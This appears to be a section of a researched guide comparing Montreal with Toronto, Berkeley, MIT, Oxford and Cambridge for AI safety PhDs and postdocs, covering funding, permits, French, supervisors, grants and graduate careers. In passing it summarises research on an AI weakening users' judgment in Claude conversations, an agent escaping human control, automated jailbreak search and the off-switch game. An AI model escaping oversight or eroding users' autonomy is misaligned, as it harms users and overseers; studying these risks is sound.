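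Quebec's research funding agency, the Fonds de recherche du Québec (2025), has a merit program for foreign students that pays $25,000 a year for three years of a PhD and $12,000 for a possible fourth. Holders are exempt from the tuition supplement, but in this budget they would still need at least $5,600 a year from a supervisor or a teaching job. The agency's ordinary doctoral scholarship was worth $25,000 a year in 2025–26, for up to four years (Fonds de recherche du Québec, 2024). McGill encourages Canadians and Quebec residents to apply for provincial and federal scholarships a year before they start, which means fall 2027 for someone starting in fall 2028.

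The PhD scholarship from IVADO, a Montreal research consortium, also paid $25,000 a year, but IVADO has closed it after five competitions and 58 awards. Older guides may still mention it. IVADO's newer program funds research on problems of national importance and supports students through that research, so students can ask their supervisor about it.

### Permits and French

Foreign students need a Quebec Acceptance Certificate (CAQ), which is the province's approval, and a federal study permit. They can apply once the university has sent its official admission letter. They also have to prove they have enough money, using a letter from their supervisor that states their yearly funding. Someone who gets an answer in April has about five months to do all this before September, so it is best to ask for the supervisor's letter immediately.

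According to Mila, the research master's does not require French, even though the Université de Montréal teaches mainly in French. For the PhD, the university's admission procedure requires sufficient knowledge of French, English and any other language the research needs. But an applied linguist at the university who recruits through Mila writes in *Information for Prospective Students* that the computer science PhD requires no French, while the linguistics and translation PhDs require level B2 (upper intermediate). Applicants without French should check with DIRO.

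Teaching is harder without French. DIRO posts its teaching assistant jobs in French, and assistants spend three hours a week with students for about $2,000 a term. A student who can't do this work loses some income, although the supervisor may make up the difference. McGill is an English-language university, and its mathematics department paid assistants $36.25 an hour in 2025–26 for up to 150 hours a term, or at most about $5,400. New computer science students there usually can't apply for these jobs until their second term.

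French matters most to people who want to stay. Mila describes it as an asset for finding internships and jobs in Quebec, and the province weighs it heavily when selecting permanent immigrants. Four or five years is enough time to learn French, but few people can learn it during the last year of a thesis.

### Postdocs

Professors hire postdocs whenever they have money and a project, so there is no yearly application period. Applicants can email a professor or apply through MyMila, and the person hired registers at the professor's university. Mila's *Postdoctoral Fellowships* lists the documents to submit: a CV, a letter of motivation, PhD transcripts, selected work, sample code and two letters of recommendation. Someone from mathematics or philosophy might find it hard to provide sample code.

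In 2025 David Rolnick of McGill and Alex Hernandez-Garcia of the Université de Montréal advertised a 12-month postdoc, with a possible extension, on machine learning for discovering materials (Mila, *Postdoc position in Machine Learning & Materials Discovery*). A postdoc on a contract that short has to start looking for the next job within a few months of arriving, so it is important to find out how likely the extension is.

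A postdoc with Bengio does not have to be about safety. *Open PostDoc Position in Machine Learning*, by Berseth and Bengio, gave priority to experience in reinforcement learning (training by reward), scientific discovery or high-impact applications. But Sören Mindermann came to Mila from a PhD at Oxford to work with Bengio on safety, and helped write the International AI Safety Report.

The Quebec merit program pays foreign postdocs $35,000 for one year. That is only about $11,000 more than the living allowance for a PhD student in the budget above, and well below what most people with a doctorate in machine learning could earn in industry. Professors may pay more from their own grants. Applicants may also want to ask whether the money is a salary or a scholarship, because the difference can affect taxes, benefits and work permits. Mila treated postdocs as paid employees in 2023 and told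 foreigners to get a work permit, but the 2025 materials postdoc was on a scholarship.

### Internships and mentoring programs

An internship lets a student and a professor try working together before either commits to a PhD. Professors at Mila take interns throughout the year. Foreign interns and those from universities outside Mila's network register temporarily at the professor's university, according to Mila's *Research Internships*. Matt MacDermott interned at Mila on Bengio's Scientist AI while doing a PhD at Imperial College London. Quebec's merit program gives foreign students on short research stays $3,000 a month for up to four months.

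MATS, a program that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, has listed both Bengio and Krueger. MATS's *Provably safe AI* named Bengio as a mentor alongside MacDermott, Mindermann and Samuel Buteau, a research scientist at Mila. But it said Bengio's project was yet to be decided, and it still called him Mila's scientific director, a post he left in 2025. MATS's profile of Krueger named no cohort, and he is on leave in 2026. Applicants can't count on working with either of them unless the current list of mentors includes their names.

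The professional master's is easier to enter because it requires no supervisor. According to Mila's *Future Students Welcome Page*, it consists of courses followed by a paid internship in industry, and students pay for it themselves. It suits someone who wants an engineering job. The research master's is better for a future academic because it comes with a stipend, a thesis and a professor who can later write a recommendation.

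### When the best supervisor has no places

Co-supervision is often the most realistic way to work with Bengio, and half of his PhD students are already co-supervised. An applicant could name the principal supervisor on the supervision request and explain which part of the project would interest Bengio. But the principal supervisor usually controls the money and can steer the thesis away from safety if a grant requires it. A busy co-supervisor may also read drafts late or disagree with the principal about what counts as a finished thesis. Before accepting, the student should get both supervisors to agree on the topic and on how often each will meet the student.

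Students can also look for a professor in a related subject who is willing to supervise a thesis on safety. The applied linguist at the Université de Montréal works on evaluating language models and on their cultural biases, actively looks for co-supervisors, and accepts PhD students only if she can fund them. A student who wanted to test whether a model's safeguards still work in languages with little training data might do well with her. But she warns that people interested mainly in the most technical side of AI may need a different supervisor. A student who ignored such a warning could spend years without expert criticism of the safety work, and would finish with a recommendation from someone few safety researchers know. Publishing with a safety researcher elsewhere during the PhD would reduce both problems, so applicants should ask whether the professor allows outside collaborations.

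## Montreal compared with other academic centers

Other universities are a fallback for applicants who find no place in Montreal, and a better first choice for some. The table compares Montreal with five other places to do a PhD in AI safety: Toronto, the University of California, Berkeley, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Oxford and Cambridge. It lists only the best-known supervisors. The last column is for foreign students and is based on 2025 rules, so they should check it before applying.

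| Place | Safety supervisors | Main problems | PhD | Computing power | Nearby | Work after the PhD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal | Yoshua Bengio; David Krueger (on leave in 2026) | Honest predictors, guardrails, monitoring | 4–5 years; funding varies | Mila's cluster and a national one | LawZero | Up to 3 years |
| Toronto | David Duvenaud, Roger Grosse, Tim Rudner | Loss of human influence, testing models, tracing behavior to training data | 4–5 years or more; most foreigners pay Canadian tuition | Vector Institute's cluster and a national one | Schwartz Reisman Institute, the AI company Cohere | Up to 3 years |
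| Berkeley | Stuart Russell, Anca Dragan | AI that is unsure what people want | 4–7 years; usually full funding | University clusters, supervisors' grants | METR, FAR AI, MATS; OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco | Up to 3 years, then often a visa lottery |
| MIT | Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Max Tegmark | Human values, interpretability | 5–6 years; usually full funding | University clusters, supervisors' grants | Harvard | Up to 3 years, then often a visa lottery |
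| Oxford | Philip Torr, Yarin Gal | Interpretability, robustness | 3–4 years; competitive scholarships | National clusters | London, an hour away | 3 years |
| Cambridge | No obvious successor to Krueger | Long-term risk and governance | 3–4 years; competitive scholarships | National cluster in the city | London, an hour away | 3 years |

Foreign graduates can work for about three years after their degree in all three countries, so the rules for staying longer matter more. American companies, unlike American universities, usually have to enter a lottery for a foreign employee's work visa. Canada promised in its June 2026 AI strategy to speed up entry for AI specialists and ease their path to permanent residency, according to University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization*. But Quebec selects its own skilled immigrants and favors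 French speakers, so someone who speaks only English will probably find it easier to settle in Toronto.

Many American universities admit PhD students straight from a bachelor's degree. Montreal normally expects a two-year master's first, so the two degrees together take six or seven years, no faster than at Berkeley. American computer science departments usually cover PhD students' tuition and pay them a stipend, regardless of citizenship. Toronto charges most foreign PhD students the Canadian rate, while McGill charges them about $16,000 a year more unless they get a waiver.

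### Toronto, the closest rival

The University of Toronto draws on the same federal research money as Montreal, and its students don't need French or a Quebec acceptance certificate. The Vector Institute is Toronto's counterpart to Mila, and the university's Schwartz Reisman Institute studies how technology affects society. Geoffrey Hinton is an emeritus professor and advises the Schwartz Reisman Institute, so students can't expect him to supervise a thesis.

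Toronto probably has more room for new safety students than Montreal. Duvenaud, who works on catastrophic risk and on how to govern AI that matches people at most tasks, usually takes about one graduate student a year, according to the University of Toronto's *How to join my research group*. Nearly all of them have already done closely related research. He recommends Rudner, who was due to start in fall 2026 and would probably take many students. *Tim G. J. Rudner* lists trustworthy AI agents and the regulation of frontier models among his interests. A new professor has few former students to ask about his supervision, but he needs students and has time for them. Grosse was taking graduate students but not postdocs in 2025, according to the University of Toronto's *Graduate Students*. If Grosse took one student a year and Rudner two, the three professors would take about four in total, compared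 with about one for Bengio.

Both Duvenaud and Grosse have close ties to Anthropic. Duvenaud recently finished a long sabbatical on its alignment science team, and Grosse is on the staff of its alignment team, where he traces models' behavior back to their training data, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Who We Are*. Such ties can give academics access to data that universities lack. Duvenaud and his coauthors examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for signs that it was weakening users' ability to judge and decide for themselves, in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which he summarizes in *David Kristjanson Duvenaud*. Severe risks appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but much more often when people asked about relationships or how to live. Users also rated the riskier conversations higher, so training models on such ratings could make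 the problem worse. A student in Montreal with ordinary access to Claude could not have done this study, because it required the company's records.

The ties also have drawbacks. Grosse divides his time between Anthropic and a university, much as Bengio divides his between LawZero and Mila, and a student would need to know what the company may keep secret. Someone who agrees with Bengio that researchers should leave the frontier companies may not want a supervisor who works for one.

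The AI safety communities in the two cities partly overlap. Duvenaud, Krueger and others wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which argues that people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever seizes power. It would be enough for machines to become a cheaper or better option than people for work, decisions and companionship, until institutions no longer needed people. LawZero's website also has a profile of Duvenaud, *David Duvenaud*, though it does not give his role there. The Toronto AI Safety Reading Group is open to anyone, and in June 2026 CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, held a short AI safety school in Toronto for early PhD students and master's students planning a PhD.

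### What Canada funds in each city

CIFAR runs the research program of the federal Canadian AI Safety Institute. Catherine Régis of Montreal and Nicolas Papernot of Toronto co-direct the program. It has $27 million and initially focused on current and emerging risks, not on the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival (Lowey, 2025, *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*). In 2025 it awarded $2.4 million to 12 projects (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*).

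The table counts the program's 2025 and 2026 projects by the lead researcher's city. The data come from CIFAR's lists and, for the networks, Academica's *CIFAR launches two AI solution networks*. Researchers at other Ontario universities help lead both networks.

| Projects | Montreal | Toronto | Edmonton | Vancouver | Waterloo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst grants, 2025 ($100,000 each) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
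| Networks, 2025 ($700,000 each) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alignment grants, 2026 ($165,000 each) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Catalyst grants, 2026 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Montreal and Toronto did equally well in CIFAR's first funding round, but Toronto has since won funding for seven projects and Montreal for one. This is only weak evidence that Toronto is stronger, because CIFAR lists only the winners and Montreal's researchers may not have applied. The networks work on fake evidence in court and bias against dialects. Most of the 2026 Catalyst grants fund work on social questions such as political persuasion.

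The alignment grants are more relevant to catastrophic risk. They are part of an international project led by the UK AI Security Institute and include computing power (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Zhijing Jin in Toronto will use game theory to look for guarantees about groups of AI agents. In Edmonton, Bei Jiang will estimate the rates of failures too rare for ordinary tests to catch, and Linglong Kong will study whether retraining a misbehaving model is a reliable safeguard.

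For a student, Montreal's four CIFAR AI safety grants from 2025 are most useful as a list of possible supervisors. Bengio's project aims to build a guardrail for AI agents, which is close to LawZero's plan. Gauthier Gidel, also at the Université de Montréal, is automating the search for inputs that make a language model break its safety rules. Foutse Khomh of Polytechnique Montréal is developing safety tests for AI in robots, cars and software, and Jackie Cheung of McGill is studying how programmers can keep control of AI that writes code. Each grant could support up to two postdocs but lasted one year (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*), which is too short to pay for a PhD.

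The federal government's newer commitments are larger but less specific. Its June 2026 strategy gives the Canadian AI Safety Institute $50 million to track risks, do research and evaluate models (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*). It gives $130 million to turning research into businesses (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). The number of Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which support professors in all areas of AI, will rise from 143 to nearly 200, and some of the new chairs could supervise safety research. The government also promises a supercomputer by 2031, which may be too late to help much with a PhD that starts in 2028.

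LawZero's joint funding from Canada and Germany, up to $300 million, is about eleven times the budget of the whole CIFAR program. Almost all of Montreal's advantage in public money is therefore at LawZero rather than at the city's universities.

### Berkeley, MIT and the British universities

Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI has worked on safety since 2016. It is smaller than its *Our People* list suggests. The list includes ten professors, but only five now teach at Berkeley, and two of those, Emma Pierson and Serina Chang, mainly study health and society. Some entries are years old. Russell, the center's best-known professor, mentors five of the postdocs on the list.

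The center's best-known idea is an alternative to Scientist AI. In 2017 Hadfield-Menell, a PhD student at Berkeley, and his advisors analyzed a robot that can act, switch itself off or let a person decide. Suppose the robot estimates a 60% chance that its action would be worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it would be worth −10. Acting is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Letting the person decide is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, if the person always recognizes a bad action and stops it.

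The robot therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone while it is unsure what the person wants. It would gain less by asking if people often misjudged its actions, and nothing if it were certain that the action was good. Bengio wants to build a system with no goals, whereas this approach keeps the goals and makes the AI uncertain about them. A student who finds this approach more promising has a good reason to prefer Berkeley, or MIT, where Hadfield-Menell is now a professor. MIT also has Tegmark, a physicist who cofounded the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter.

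Berkeley's other great advantage is that METR, FAR AI and the frontier companies are close enough for students to talk to people there in person. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (2026) also invited about 250 people to its tenth annual workshop. Montreal has one large safety organization, LawZero, so a student who loses confidence in its approach has few alternatives in the city.

The British universities offer a shorter PhD and easy access to London, where the UK AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind have offices. Oxford has produced work close to Bengio's concerns. Michael Cohen, who did his PhD there with Michael Osborne, identified conditions under which an advanced planning agent would escape human control, then became a postdoc with Russell. Fazl Barez worked on safety and interpretability in Torr's group, according to the ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*. But in 2024 Oxford closed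 its Future of Humanity Institute, once the leading academic center for research on catastrophic risk. Krueger left Cambridge for Montreal the same year. Cambridge still has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which suits people interested in governance better than those who want to train models.

### Where graduates went

Lab websites give some idea of where researchers go after leaving these places. The table draws on Berkeley's alumni list and, for Mila, the Chandar Lab's *People* page. For the University of Toronto, it includes one graduate, whom Grosse and Hinton supervised. The Chandar Lab is a general machine learning group, so its former members are not necessarily interested in safety.

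| Group | People | Professor | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic or Meta | Safety nonprofit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, PhD students | 15 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Berkeley, postdocs and fellows | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chandar Lab, PhD students | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chandar Lab, postdocs | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Toronto, PhD student | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are far too small to compare the centers' success rates. Labs are also more likely to list people who finished and did well, and some of the jobs listed for Berkeley may be out of date. Mila's record in safety is better than the table suggests, because the table leaves out Krueger, who became a professor at Cambridge.

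Even at Berkeley, one of the field's oldest academic centers, the recent PhD graduates on the list have mostly left academia, which is a warning for anyone who wants an academic career. The three who became professors finished in 2017, 2018 and 2020. None of the six known to have finished in 2022 or later is a professor. Two went to OpenAI, one to Google DeepMind and one to Meta, while Adam Gleave and Dan Hendrycks run safety nonprofits. They may have preferred those jobs, and some may return to a university later.

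A master's degree at Mila looks like a good route to a PhD. Of the Chandar Lab's 14 former master's students, seven went on to doctoral study and one went to OpenAI.

### The case for and against Montreal

Mila's size helps mainly with becoming a good machine learning researcher. A student has more than a thousand others to learn from and can change topics without moving. It helps less with safety, because most of those people work on something else. Still, Montreal's safety community extends somewhat beyond the well-known groups. In the Chandar Lab, for example, one PhD student lists AI safety as a research area and another lists interpretability.

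Bengio is the strongest reason to choose Montreal. Few scientists of his standing have reorganized their careers around catastrophic risk, and a recommendation from him would count for a great deal with any hiring committee. But his time is limited, and a student who meets Duvenaud or Russell every week may learn more than one who meets Bengio every two months.

Unlike Toronto and Cambridge, Montreal has a large team working full time on one ambitious safety project, LawZero's Scientist AI. Montreal is by far the best city for someone who wants to work on that project. Berkeley is better for someone unsure which approach will work, because it has several organizations that disagree with one another.

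Montreal's dependence on Bengio is a serious weakness. He was born in 1964, so he will turn 69 in 2033, when a student who starts a five-year PhD in 2028 would finish. If he retired or fell ill, LawZero would lose its scientific director and Montreal would lose much of its appeal to safety researchers. Even a famous center can close, as Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did. Mila is much less likely to close, because its professors have permanent university posts and it has already replaced Bengio as scientific director without obvious harm. A student can reduce the risk further by choosing a principal supervisor who is likely to stay for the whole PhD and treating Bengio's involvement as a bonus.

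The shortage of places is a harder problem. Gidel, Khomh and Cheung all have relevant projects, and co-supervision makes room for a few more students, but this doesn't fully make up for Krueger's absence, especially for students who want a supervisor whose main concern is human extinction. Until he returns and accepts students, those applicants should also apply to Toronto.

Distance from San Francisco and London matters most to people who want a job at a company or nonprofit there. Anthropic's safety fellowship, which offers funding and a mentor for research, listed London, San Francisco, Ontario and remote work in the United States for its cohorts from July 2026, but not Quebec. A student in Montreal can partly make up for the distance with a summer internship and by writing papers with people elsewhere. Krueger, for example, is also a member of the centers at Berkeley and Cambridge, according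 to Mila. Distance matters less for theoretical work, or for experiments like those Bengio's students have run on models that anyone can use over the internet. But people also hear about jobs and unpublished results in conversation, and a student who visits Berkeley for one summer will miss most of those conversations.
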